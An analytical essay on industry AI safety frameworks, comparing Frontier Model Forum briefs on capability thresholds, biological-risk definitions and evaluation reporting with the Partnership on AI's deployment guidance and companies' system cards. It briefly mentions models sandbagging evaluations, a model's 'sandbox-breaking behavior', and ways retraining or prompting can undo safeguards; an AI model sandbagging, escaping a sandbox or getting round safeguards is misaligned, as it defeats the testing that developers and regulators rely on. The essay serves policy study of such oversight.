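The last of the early briefs, the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), draws on experts inside and outside the Forum to compare four ways of deciding when a model needs more scrutiny. A compute threshold is a limit on the computing power used in training. It is easy to measure, but small models can be dangerous and large ones harmless, so the Forum would use it only as a first filter. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and size of harm, like the limits aviation regulators set on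 catastrophic failures per flight hour. It is the most direct measure, but AI lacks the long accident record needed to calculate it. A capability threshold is an ability that calls for more scrutiny, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal, transmissible pathogen. With an outcome-based threshold, the company picks a disaster it wants to prevent and tests whether its model would make it possible.

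The Forum mildly preferred capability thresholds, the type most frameworks already used, and called them an "effective compromise" between risk and compute thresholds. It also called outcome-based thresholds, which Meta used, a "promising compromise," citing a statement that Meta had published four days before the brief.

### A relative capability assessment, step by step

In April 2025 the Forum started a series of longer technical reports. When it introduced the series, the Forum acknowledged that companies agreed on the general structure of frameworks but applied them in very different ways. It said that harmonising their practice would allow "meaningful comparisons" between different organisations' claims about the safety of their models.

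The first of the eight documents, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), is also the most practical. It describes three common ways to find out whether a model has a dangerous capability. In a relative capability assessment, the developer compares a new model with an older one that it has already judged safe. In a bottleneck assessment, the developer tests whether the model supplies a skill that experts think attackers currently lack. In a threat simulation, people or the model itself act out a large part of an attack under safe conditions.

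Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model needs special safeguards against biological misuse. Its earlier model passed thorough testing and went on sale without them. Following the Forum's report, the developer starts with a relative capability assessment and chooses benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. These should reflect broad ability, still distinguish the best models from each other, and give stable results when the wording changes. The Forum's examples include LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology research tasks, and WMDP, which tests knowledge that might interest someone planning an attack. GPQA, which has graduate-level questions, measures more general knowledge.

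The developer then tests New and Old under the same conditions, using the same prompting methods and running each benchmark several times. It checks that the test questions were not in the training data, since that would raise the score. It also checks that a low score is not caused by refusals or sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Old scores 52 on LAB-Bench, 71 on WMDP and 58 on GPQA, and New scores 47, 66 and 61. If New had scored lower on all three, the developer could reasonably conclude that it was no more dangerous than Old and stop testing. It could also stop if New performed about as well as a model that was safe only because of particular safeguards, provided it gave New the same ones. But New did better on GPQA, so the developer has to use its judgement. If Old was far from the capability threshold, three points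 probably don't matter. If Old was close, a small gain could be a real step towards the threshold, and New needs further testing. Even with lower scores, New may need further testing if it has a new kind of ability, such as helping with laboratory work through a medium that Old could not use.

At the end, the developer has a table of scores and a written argument for why New is no riskier than Old. The work takes only days because most of it is automated. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this evidence is indirect. Benchmarks test isolated tasks, researchers often have not checked whether they measure what they are supposed to, and different developers run and score the same benchmark differently.

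The report leaves the developer to decide which benchmarks to use, how many times to run them, how large a difference counts as noise, and how close to a threshold is too close. The developer can also exempt small models from assessment by setting a minimum amount of training compute, but the Forum doesn't suggest a figure.

A less obvious choice is which older model to compare a new one with. Suppose a developer thoroughly tests one model, then releases five more, each four points better than the last, and accepts each gain as modest. The fifth is 20 points better than the model that was thoroughly tested. The Forum notes that many developers decide in advance to repeat thorough testing after a set increase in performance or a set period of time. This would catch the problem if they measured from the last thoroughly tested model, but the Forum's report does not specify the starting point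 or how large the increase should be.

If New needs a bottleneck assessment, the developer may test a version trained to refuse less, since an attacker might get round the refusals. The developer could compare New's answers on troubleshooting virology experiments with those of experts. If a novice using New still does much worse than an expert, the developer can take this as evidence that the barrier remains. This stage takes between a few days and a couple of weeks. The Forum doesn't propose a score that would mean the barrier had gone, and it calls setting that score one of the "most challenging aspects" of the method.

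A threat simulation produces the most direct evidence. The developer might give one group of novices access to New and another group only ordinary online resources, and ask both to carry out a safe imitation of a dangerous procedure.

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

If 18 of 100 people succeed with New and 10 of 100 succeed without it, the uplift is eight percentage points. The Forum does not specify what level of uplift is unacceptable, and reports that there is no agreed method for estimating real-world risk from such a result. Because uplift studies are also expensive, it suggests running them periodically to assess the overall risk from AI models, and not necessarily for each release.

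The Frontier Model Forum's report leaves even the order of testing and release partly open. It allows developers to add precautionary safeguards and finish detailed tests while a limited group is already using the model. A company could therefore follow the report either by holding a model back until all its tests were complete or by giving it to trusted partners in the meantime.

The guidance is still useful to a developer without an evaluation team, which could learn from it which methods exist, roughly how long they take and which mistakes to avoid. The members' own specialists probably learned less from it. The Forum describes it as consolidating earlier work, including the members' frameworks and guidance from METR and from the British and American governments' AI safety institutes. The Forum also writes that "any methodology that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions may be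 equally valid," which left each company to decide how much testing is enough.

### The baseline that members could not agree on

The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) discusses which risks frameworks should cover and how companies set their thresholds. It describes an emerging consensus on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and models that act autonomously in dangerous ways. Autonomy was new to this list, since in November 2024 the Forum had said there was no broad consensus on which further risks to add. But according to the 2025 report, each member's framework covers "two or more" of the three areas, so a member could still leave autonomy out.

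The June report separates two decisions. A company first decides whether a model has reached a capability threshold. If it has, the company adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The members differ most clearly on the baseline needed for this second decision.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a company releases a model. Suppose that in 2023, 5 in 100 would-be attackers could complete some dangerous task with the tools they had. Models released since then have raised this to 13 in 100, and a new model would raise it to 17. That is four percentage points above today's rate and 12 above the 2023 rate. A company that tolerates an increase of five points would release the model if it used today's baseline and withhold it if it used the 2023 one. The Forum calls the gradual accumulation of small increases "risk creep". But a company that keeps to a fixed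 baseline may fall behind less careful rivals without making the world any safer.

The six members had different policies in June 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model, but could reconsider its safeguards if a rival reached the same capability without equivalent protection. OpenAI could relax its safeguards after a rival released a comparable model without them, provided it announced the change and confirmed that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. Google said its use of the protocols in its framework might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft compared a model with the tools already available.

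After setting out all six, the Forum called the choice of baseline "an open question" that would benefit from harmonised practice. It came closest to a proposal in suggesting that companies could commit to being as strict as the "current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. Two members, OpenAI and Anthropic, had already promised to stay more protective than the competitor that prompted them to change their safeguards. The Forum's version would be weaker in that it would let everyone's standards fall together, but more demanding about sharing information.

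This counts against the practice account. Google was publicly making its own precautions conditional on what other companies did, and three of its main competitors were in the same small organisation. An industry body is well placed to solve this problem because each company can agree to a stricter rule on condition that the others do too. The Forum explained the disagreement clearly and quoted every member's policy, but it did not publicly ask any member to change. It may have tried in private and failed.

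### Safeguards, outside assessors and the work of 2026

Most of the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) lists the safeguards that members use or are researching. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, train a model to refuse, monitor how people use it, restrict who has access, or help others defend themselves. The Forum also explains how these methods can fail. For example, a user can put knowledge that was filtered out of the training data into a prompt, and a small amount of retraining can restore knowledge that a developer tried to make the model forget. The Forum describes developers testing safeguards both separately and together, since safeguards that work alone can fail in combination. But it accepts that other approaches may be "equally valid", and it sets no minimum level of protection.

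The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) describes three roles for assessors from outside a company. They can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or examining its reasoning, test the robustness of its conclusions with methods of their own choosing, or supplement its staff, for example when a biosecurity expert helps design a test. Without these distinctions, a company that hired a biologist to write questions could claim to have had an outside assessment even though nobody outside had checked its conclusions. However, the report also allows sufficiently independent staff inside the company to do some of the robustness testing, which blurs the distinction between outside and internal assessment.

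The Forum recommends these assessments "where appropriate" but doesn't require any of them, and it leaves their timing and depth to the developer. It explains that members often differ in their aims and methods, and that it is describing current practices "rather than prescribed standards", which did not yet exist.

The Forum's work has since become more specialised. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, published in February 2026, is the first report in the series to cover a single danger. By then every member had identified advanced cyberattacks as a key risk in its framework. The Forum points out that companies must also weigh the benefits to defenders, who can use the same skill as attackers to find flaws and then fix them. According to its publications list, the Forum's other subjects in 2026 include whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning, how to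 secure AI agents, and how to test for weapons and cyber risks in several languages.

### Could a company fail these recommendations?

A recommendation is good evidence for the practice account if a company could fail to follow it, an outsider could tell if it did, and following it requires more than the least demanding member already does. The comparison below covers six recommendations and practices from the documents.

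| Recommendation or practice | Could a company fail it? | Could an outsider tell? | Does it go beyond the least demanding member? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult specialists in the danger (July 2024) | Only by consulting nobody | Only if the company describes whom it consulted | Probably not, since it came from members' own experts |
| Publish some test questions and hide others (July 2024) | Yes, if it were a firm recommendation | Yes | Possibly, but the Forum called it only "a promising way" |
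| Commit to a pause if risk stays too high (November 2024) | Yes | Yes for the written commitment, rarely for an actual pause | No, since existing frameworks had it and Seoul required it |
| Test a version of the model that refuses less (April 2025) | Yes | Only if the company reports which version it tested | Unknown |
| Keep assessors separate from the team building the model (April 2025) | Yes | Rarely | Perhaps, since the Forum said "most" developers did it |
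| Use outside assessors (August 2025) | No, because the developer decides when it is appropriate | Often, if either side publishes | No |

None of the six clearly meets all three conditions. The pause commitment comes closest, because anyone can check whether a framework includes it. It changed little when the Forum published it, but if a member later dropped it, readers could find out by comparing the old and new versions of the member's framework. Separating the two teams might go beyond what some members did, but outsiders would need to know who reports to whom to verify it. The Forum also describes the separation as something developers do and does not tell members to adopt it.

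The Frontier Model Forum's documents are often worded so that a company cannot fail to follow them. For example, the Forum explains in its April 2025 report that writing down a test plan in advance stops evaluators from adjusting their criteria after they see the results. It adds that some developers "may also at times choose" to do this, and that it is sometimes undesirable because evaluators discover flaws in their designs during the test. Both points are reasonable, but a company would be consistent with the report whether it always wrote a plan in advance or never did.

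Whether outsiders can check a practice also depends on what companies publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological risks. These were among the most detailed model reports of spring 2025, yet each included useful details that the others left out. Outsiders therefore could not find the same facts about all three companies' tests, although all three belong to the Forum. The reports came out at about the same time as the Forum's guidance on capability assessments, so the gaps are not evidence that the companies ignored it. But STREAM shows that by 2025 a document on testing could be precise enough for researchers to grade a company's report against it.

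### Whether vocabulary has to come first

The Forum's defenders can reply that shared vocabulary has to come before standards, because nobody can require a safeguard evaluation until companies agree on what one is. In December 2024, the Frontier Model Forum found that evaluations still differed in their methods, purpose and terminology. Others have since used the Forum's definitions. For example, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo with recommendations for future risk management standards, cites the Forum when it explains what a framework does.

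There is also a good argument against setting standards too early. Benchmarks become useless once most models get nearly everything right, and a rule that named a particular test could keep companies running it long after that point. The documents still became more specific over time, moving from six pieces of general advice to a report on methods and then to one on a single danger. The Forum went further in biology, where its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) described an emerging industry consensus on a core threshold.

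This reply explains the vagueness about testing methods better than the vagueness about disclosure. A standard could let companies choose their own tests but require them to report which version of a model they tested, how many times they ran each test and which older model they used for comparison. The Forum discussed all these issues in April 2025, so by then it had the terms it needed to write such a rule. Its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page lists "standardized evaluation protocols and reporting requirements" among the goals. Apart from a brief on reporting biological tests, no title on its publications list up to the end of July 2026 mentions either one.

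By mid-2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum had only partly adopted a common vocabulary. The Forum's June report used "enabling capability thresholds" as the general term and listed the terms members used. Google had "Critical Capability Levels", Amazon had "Critical Capability Thresholds", and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had "Capability Thresholds". These terms meant much the same thing, so the Forum's general term helps regulators compare the companies' frameworks.

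None of this shows how people inside the companies use the documents. An evaluator might hear about a better test in a Forum workshop and introduce it the following week. If the Forum published a brief on the test months later, a reader would think it codified an existing practice, even though the workshop had changed what a member company did. Evaluators might also contribute to a detailed report and then carry on as before. Companies' internal test plans from before and after a workshop would help tell these cases apart, but outsiders can usually read only the system card that follows.

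## Shared definitions for biological risk

The Forum's members have come closest to a common standard on biological risk. The three issue briefs from its biology meetings cover how to classify biological tests, how much to publish about them, and when a model needs stronger safeguards. Because a careless publication on these subjects could help an attacker, the Forum promises on its *AI-Bio Workstream* page to publish such material only after experts have reviewed it.

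### Sorting the tests

The Frontier Model Forum's December 2024 taxonomy classified tests by method and by subject. The three methods were benchmarks, red-team exercises, and controlled studies. Controlled studies measure uplift by comparing people who use the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search.

The Forum also named four subjects for tests. Tests of scientific knowledge cover ordinary biological facts, and tests of scientific reasoning cover research skills such as reviewing literature or interpreting a graph. Tests of hazardous knowledge check whether a model can supply what someone would need at one of six stages of a biological attack, from the first idea to making the effects worse. Tests of automated processes check whether the model can carry out such steps itself.

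A company that says its model "passed biological testing" could mean any combination of these, and the combinations support very different conclusions. High benchmark scores, for example, are weak evidence of uplift. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues said in February 2026 that it was still unclear whether models that do well on biology benchmarks help novices more than the internet does.

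The taxonomy mostly codified what some members already did. The Forum attached what it called an incomplete list of 18 papers, model reports and posts describing biological tests. Nine came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which together had already used all three methods. Amazon and Microsoft do not appear in the list. They may have been testing without publishing, or they may have learned something from the brief.

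### What the threshold means

On 12 May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum published its most specific definition of danger. It had found that its members' frameworks set nearly the same threshold, which a model meets if it could significantly enable "individuals or groups with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce, or deploy biological threats", compared with what those people could do using other available resources. The Forum calls this the "non-expert uplift" threshold.

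The definition focuses on people with limited expertise because there are so many of them. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic said that a model with this ability could greatly increase the number of people able to do such damage, and that it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), people who work on these risks often cite Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people in a 1995 nerve gas attack on Tokyo trains. They worry that AI could make a similar attack easier for other groups.

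"Significantly" is the hardest word to apply. The Forum acknowledged that every member used this word or a near equivalent, such as "meaningful" or "material", and that each developer has to judge for itself how much help that means. Suppose that novices in a safe laboratory exercise complete two steps out of ten without a model and four with it. The Forum's definition would allow one company to call this significant because the model doubled their progress, and another to call it insignificant because nobody came close to finishing.

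The Forum recommended the threshold mainly as a reason to assess a model further or add safeguards, and a company does not have to withhold a model that reaches it. Its reasoning was that information alone may not be enough for an attacker, who also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials.

The Forum also recommended that developers combine several tests, and it listed five abilities that would suggest a model had reached the threshold: developing or judging ideas for a biological threat, helping to acquire materials, helping with design, helping with release, and doing biological research autonomously. But it said it was still unclear which combination of results would establish that a model had reached the threshold, so two companies could collect the same evidence and reach different decisions.

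### The members' thresholds compared

The table compares the six members' own thresholds. Anthropic's wording comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version of its frontier AI framework in force since 8 July 2026. Anthropic uses CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. The other entries use wording the Forum collected in May 2025, which the companies may have since revised. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

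| Company and threshold | Whom the model helps | What they could do with its help | What the definition compares it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 (2026) | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and use, a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| Anthropic, CB-2 (2026) | A well-funded team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Develop and use a new weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19 | The best AI models of 2023 |
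| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or have the model produce a regulated or new one by itself | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | Someone with few resources | Become substantially more able to cause a mass casualty event | Not stated |
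| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Carry out complex chemical and biological work | Other research and tools now available |
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert | Reliably produce and use a CBRN weapon | Other public research and tools |
| Microsoft, Critical | A low-skilled person, or an expert | Produce a known CBRN weapon (low-skilled), or a highly dangerous new one (expert) | Not stated |

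All six describe help for people who could not otherwise do serious harm, so the Forum's claim of a shared core is fair. But Google DeepMind defines these people by their lack of resources, while most of the others define them by their lack of skill. A trained biologist with no money could fall under Google DeepMind's threshold but would not count as one of OpenAI's novices.

Companies also assign the same ability to different risk levels. In May 2025, a model reached Microsoft's highest level, Critical, if it significantly lowered the barriers for a low-skilled person. OpenAI put help for novices at High, one level below its highest.

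The baselines varied as well. OpenAI used the earliest, the tools of 2021, before chatbots were widely available. The Forum left the choice of baseline open for biology, as it did a month later in its general report on thresholds.

The Forum's collection covers only its own members, so agreement among them does not show whether other developers draw the same line.

Members have less in common on the safeguards that should follow when the line is crossed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (July 2025) covered much the same kinds of safeguard as the Forum's general report a month earlier. The Forum identified only two techniques that every member's framework named, refusal training and automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. Some frameworks also named measures such as filtering the training data or releasing a model in stages.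 The Forum noted that the frameworks did not specify which techniques suited biological risks.

Anthropic has described its response in the most detail. At CB-1, it promises filters that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, ongoing attempts to break its own safeguards, and security against theft of the model. At CB-2, it would apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use and send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the most worrying threats.

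Anthropic sells its most capable model in two versions, and the widely available one, Claude Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Organisations can apply for the less restricted version, Mythos. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40 per cent fewer biology requests than its predecessor, though Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Developers lose business when they block legitimate research, so they have a commercial reason to keep filters narrow.

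### Which came first

The shared threshold in the Forum's brief codified policies that the member companies already had. According to its version history, Anthropic added a threshold for help to moderately resourced state programmes on 31 March 2025, six weeks before the Forum published the brief (Anthropic, 2026). The Forum cited all six members' frameworks as the basis for its consensus.

Members may have shared some definitions earlier, in meetings. The Forum's biology workstream was already running in August 2024, when several members had yet to publish a framework, so their specialists could have borrowed ideas from each other while drafting. Similar wording in the published frameworks fits that explanation, but it would also appear if the companies had read each other's policies or consulted the same outside biologists.

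In its July 2025 brief, the Forum still classed identity checks for access to certain abilities as experimental. The Irish Times reported that by September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had programmes to vet users for access to advanced capabilities. The Forum did not originate the idea, since Anthropic had announced in October 2024 that it was building tiered access with checks on each partner. But the Forum may have helped the other two companies adopt it sooner.

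Anthropic has since moved away from the shared wording. In May 2025 its threshold covered help with obtaining, producing "or" deploying CBRN weapons. The 2026 version covers only models that help people create or obtain weapons "and" deploy them. It also drops radiological and nuclear weapons and the comparison with online resources of 2023. Anthropic may not have intended the change from "or" to "and" to matter, but on a literal reading, a model that helps with only one stage would have met the old definition and might not meet the new one.

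The definition for new weapons changed more. In May 2025 it covered models that could substantially uplift a state programme, for example by greatly speeding up its existing work. In May 2026 Anthropic revised it to require a model that can functionally replace the scarce specialists whose absence holds such projects back. Anthropic called this a clarification, not a substantive revision, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. But the change looks substantive, because a model could greatly speed up an expert team without replacing the world's best specialist.

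The November 2026 results for Mythos 5.2 show why this matters. Anthropic's system card describes an exercise in which teams used the model on scientific problems, including one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Of the 16 people on that problem, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important. Because the model speeds people up but does not replace a leading expert, Anthropic had good grounds to place it below CB-2 as now written. The decision would have been harder under the 2025 language, which referred to "substantially accelerating" people's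 work.

The shared threshold also matters less to Anthropic's decisions than it did, because the company now assumes that its leading models have crossed CB-1. It treated Claude Opus 5 this way in July 2026 and later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections. The open question for new models is whether they have crossed CB-2, for which the Forum has no agreed definition. In May 2025 the members fully agreed only on the importance of measuring how much models help low-skilled people, although several also had thresholds for experts.

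Experts as well as novices have misused AI models. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) covered experts as well as beginners. It distinguished the risk that AI agents could let more people use specialised biological software from the risk that they could help skilled people build something more harmful than they otherwise could. The Forum recommended testing agents and biological software together, since either might look safe alone. It called its findings preliminary and did not propose a threshold for experts.

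### What the Forum wants companies to publish

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* set out who should receive which details of a biological safety evaluation. The Forum wanted to limit information hazards and attention hazards. An information hazard is knowledge that could help someone do harm, such as the exact wording that gets a model to reveal something dangerous. An attention hazard arises when a report alerts people to a method of attack they had not considered.

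The Forum sorted 18 kinds of information into three tiers. Eleven belong to the public tier, including the research question, the models tested, the participants' expertise, the main findings and the study's limitations. Four, including detailed methods and a full account of the attack that evaluators had in mind, should go only to trusted experts, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers. The last three, which are training data, private datasets and specific weaknesses in a model, should stay with those responsible for managing the risk. The Forum suggested that companies could share a weakness more widely once they had fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

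These recommendations are easier to check than most of the Forum's general advice, because an outsider can look for each disclosure in a system card. If a company uses a benchmark, for instance, it should publish one example question with the hazardous details removed. If the benchmark is public, the company should also report the method and results in full. If people took part in the test, it should report how well they did.

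However, for eight of the 18 items, including the models tested and the main findings, the Forum allowed the tier to depend on the results. A company that leaves one of these out can say that the result was too dangerous to publish, and outsiders usually can't tell whether it was.

### Whether system cards follow the tiers

Anthropic's cards come reasonably close. Two months after the tiers brief, Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reported ten sets of biological tests, which covered all three methods in the Forum's taxonomy. Anthropic also published its main conclusion. It could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the level of help that called for stronger safeguards, so it released the model with them. The Forum assigned this kind of information to the public tier. But the Forum's list shows that Anthropic had already reported a benchmark and a controlled study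 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, so the brief did not start this practice.

The record is patchier across companies. The comparison with the STREAM standard found gaps in the reports of three members in spring 2025, when the tiers brief was only weeks or months old. Later evidence is not much better. Although the Forum had given companies common names for their tests, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that biological evaluations remain hard to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. It also found that companies pay less consistent attention to programmes for trusted users, where a model may have fewer safeguards.

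In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers of Anthropic's September 2026 card agreed with Anthropic that the model probably did not reach CB-2. They were less satisfied with the evidence, which depended heavily on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts. Only three of them had assessed the model's help with chemical weapons.

The reviewers also doubted one automated test, in which people and the model worked on the same RNA design problem. People had two to three hours, while the model had a two-hour limit on its use of tools and an allowance of one million tokens (the small units of text that models process), which would cost a customer about $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had received between two and ten times as many resources, so the test may have understated what the model could do. As outsiders, they could make this estimate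 only because Anthropic had published the limits. Under its tiers, the Forum would share details of how evaluators enhanced a model only with trusted experts, though it acknowledged that many experts wanted these details to be public. Anthropic therefore disclosed more than the Forum might have asked of it.

### Secrecy and checking

Companies have good reasons to withhold some biological details. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious use of Google DeepMind's models, told the Irish Times that the information needed to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. A company can't easily publish a test of such knowledge without giving some of it away. Warning the public that a particular model will answer dangerous questions would also tell attackers which model to use.

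Yet most of what the reviewers of Mythos 5.1 wanted would not help an attacker. A company can consult more experts, show how a score changes when the model has a bigger allowance, and state beforehand what result would count as crossing a threshold, all without revealing how to make a weapon. Information hazards are therefore a poor excuse for not stating that result. Anthropic gives a different reason in its 2026 policy, saying it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. This may well be true, but it leaves readers to trust the company's judgement.

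A developer has more reason to understate a model's danger than to exaggerate it, because announcing that a model is above a threshold means taking on expensive safeguards. In the tiers brief, the Forum reported that some experts therefore wanted more transparency when a company claims that a model lacks an ability, partly because such a model gives an attacker little to exploit. Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2 is a claim of this kind.

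Independent assessors could read confidential material and publish only their conclusions, which would allow scrutiny while keeping the material secret. The Forum's middle tier already allows for this. Anthropic gave outside organisations a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess other dangers, such as models acting autonomously, but according to the reviewers it disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks. They pointed to a report by the research group SecureBio on one of Anthropic's earlier risk assessments as an example of how to do this.

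A new British AI Biosecurity Lab could give companies another place to share sensitive findings. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, according to Hindustan Times. If the lab also judged the companies' tests, up to two thirds of this money could come from the firms it was judging.

Outsiders also need to know whether a company's safeguards are switched on. According to Anthropic's own August 2026 risk report, its filters against biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The Forum's tiers cover reports of evaluations, so a company could follow them without revealing a lapse like this one. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) argues for going beyond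 voluntary safeguards and calls for clear triggers that would require action before a crisis.

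## The Partnership's guidance and what its partners did with it

The Partnership published two sets of guidance for generative AI in 2023, one on releasing foundation models and one on synthetic media. Both cover many subjects that the Forum does not address. The main difference between them is that organisations that backed the synthetic media practices had to write publicly about how they applied them, while the companies that helped to draft the foundation-model guidance have had no such duty.

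### How a developer gets its list

The Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* works like an online form in which the developer first picks one of three levels of capability. A specialised model does a narrow job, such as generating music. An advanced model either has many uses or does one thing that people could easily misuse, such as imitating a voice. A frontier model goes well beyond the state of the art.

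The developer then picks one of four kinds of release. With open access, it publishes the model's weights (the numbers the model learns in training) so anyone can download and run the model. With restricted access, customers use the model through a controlled service without getting a copy. A research release shares a model to demonstrate an idea, and closed development limits the model to staff and a few outside testers.

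The form then displays guidelines for that combination. Most have both baseline practices, which the Partnership calls a suggested minimum, and recommended practices that go further, while the rest have only one kind. On security, for example, the baseline for frontier models includes trying to break into the system before release, and one recommended practice is to pay outsiders who find flaws. Only a frontier model with restricted access gets all 22 guidelines.

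Suppose a developer has built a general chatbot and plans to publish its weights. It picks "advanced" and "open" and receives 19 guidelines. A year later it builds a much stronger model, which can also operate other software, and sells access without releasing the weights. It picks "frontier" and "restricted" and receives 22. The table shows the main changes. The guidelines for the first model come from the website's list, and those for the second come from a checklist that the Partnership published in November 2024 as part of its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023).

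| Subject | Advanced, open (19 guidelines) | Frontier, restricted (22 guidelines) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | No separate guideline | Write a "pre-systems card" with plans for data, tests and safeguards before research begins |
| Development | No separate guideline | Forecast the model's abilities, start small, test at each stage, then try a limited release |
| Outside evaluators | Give them controlled access | Also give them enough access, computing power and time before release |
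| Attacks on safeguards | Test whether further training could undo them | Keep checking whether users can get round them |
| Limits on use | Publish a licence that bans harmful uses, and build in safety features that are hard to remove | Set terms of use, check customers' identity or eligibility, filter content and limit the rate of use |
| Monitoring | Follow public feedback, for example on GitHub | Monitor the deployed model continuously |
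| Withdrawal | Stop hosting the model or change its licence | Restrict, suspend or retire it |
| Publishing details | Publish the model's "key ingredients" | The same, except where publication would be too dangerous |
| Jobs | No separate guideline | Assess and disclose severe risks to the labour market |

Most of these changes follow from who controls the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up the ability to monitor customers and switch the model off, so it has to do more before release, including testing what happens when someone else retrains the model. The extra planning for frontier models is there because nobody yet knows what they can do.

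If the developer also decided to publish the weights of its stronger model, the form would give it almost nothing. For "frontier" and "open", the only advice is to start with restricted access and consider opening up later. That may be sound, but a developer that rejects it gets no list of practices for the riskiest combination.

The developer also chooses its own category, and the definitions are open to interpretation. Under the website's criteria, a model may count as frontier if its provider lets it take actions in the real world. Yet the examples of the lower category, "advanced", include ChatGPT and Claude, whose developers now sell versions that can do this. The Partnership on AI tells developers in doubt to pick the higher category, but nobody checks their choice. A company that picked "advanced" and "restricted" would not see the pre-systems card.

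### Adapters, hosts and application developers

People who commented on the 2023 version pointed out that the company that trains an open model shares responsibility for it with others. According to the Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, these comments led to wider recommendations in 2024. The Partnership published them in July and turned them into a checklist in November. The recommendations cover model adapters, which retrain an open model for a purpose such as medicine; hosting services such as Hugging Face, which let people download or run models; and application developers, which build products on the models.

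The open-model checklist in the Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) contains 15 measures. Ten are meant to prevent misuse, two to detect it and three to respond to it, and the checklist assigns each to a type of company. For example, if someone retrains an open model to produce abusive images and uploads the result to a hosting service, the original developer should have filtered abusive material out of the training data, and the hosting service should respond to complaints by removing the model or making it harder to find. Companies that build the model into products should filter its output. These companies can't do much if the person keeps the model on a home computer.

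The Partnership acknowledges such gaps, giving a limitation for nearly every measure. It concedes, for example, that licences are hard to enforce and that there was no robust way to watermark text. It also phrases many of the measures as things companies "could" do, so a hosting service can skip those without violating the guidance.

The Partnership gives developers of open models two different lists. The website's 19 guidelines for advanced, open models include paying data workers fairly, checking for effects on human rights and measuring environmental impact. The open-model checklist concentrates on misuse and leaves out all three.

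### Who drafted it and who follows it

More than 40 institutions took part in the consultation, but a working group with 15 named members did the drafting. Madhulika Srikumar, the Partnership's lead on AI safety, ran the process and was one of the 15. Eight members, a narrow majority, worked at Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Five came from research and policy organisations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and two from the Partnership. The ACLU took part through a steering committee.

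Having staff in the working group did not commit a company to anything. The Partnership on AI says the text does not represent the views of the contributors or their organisations. Its website has ten statements of support, including some from executives or staff at Google, IBM, Intel, Meta and Microsoft. They praise the process and the document, but none includes a promise that a company will follow it.

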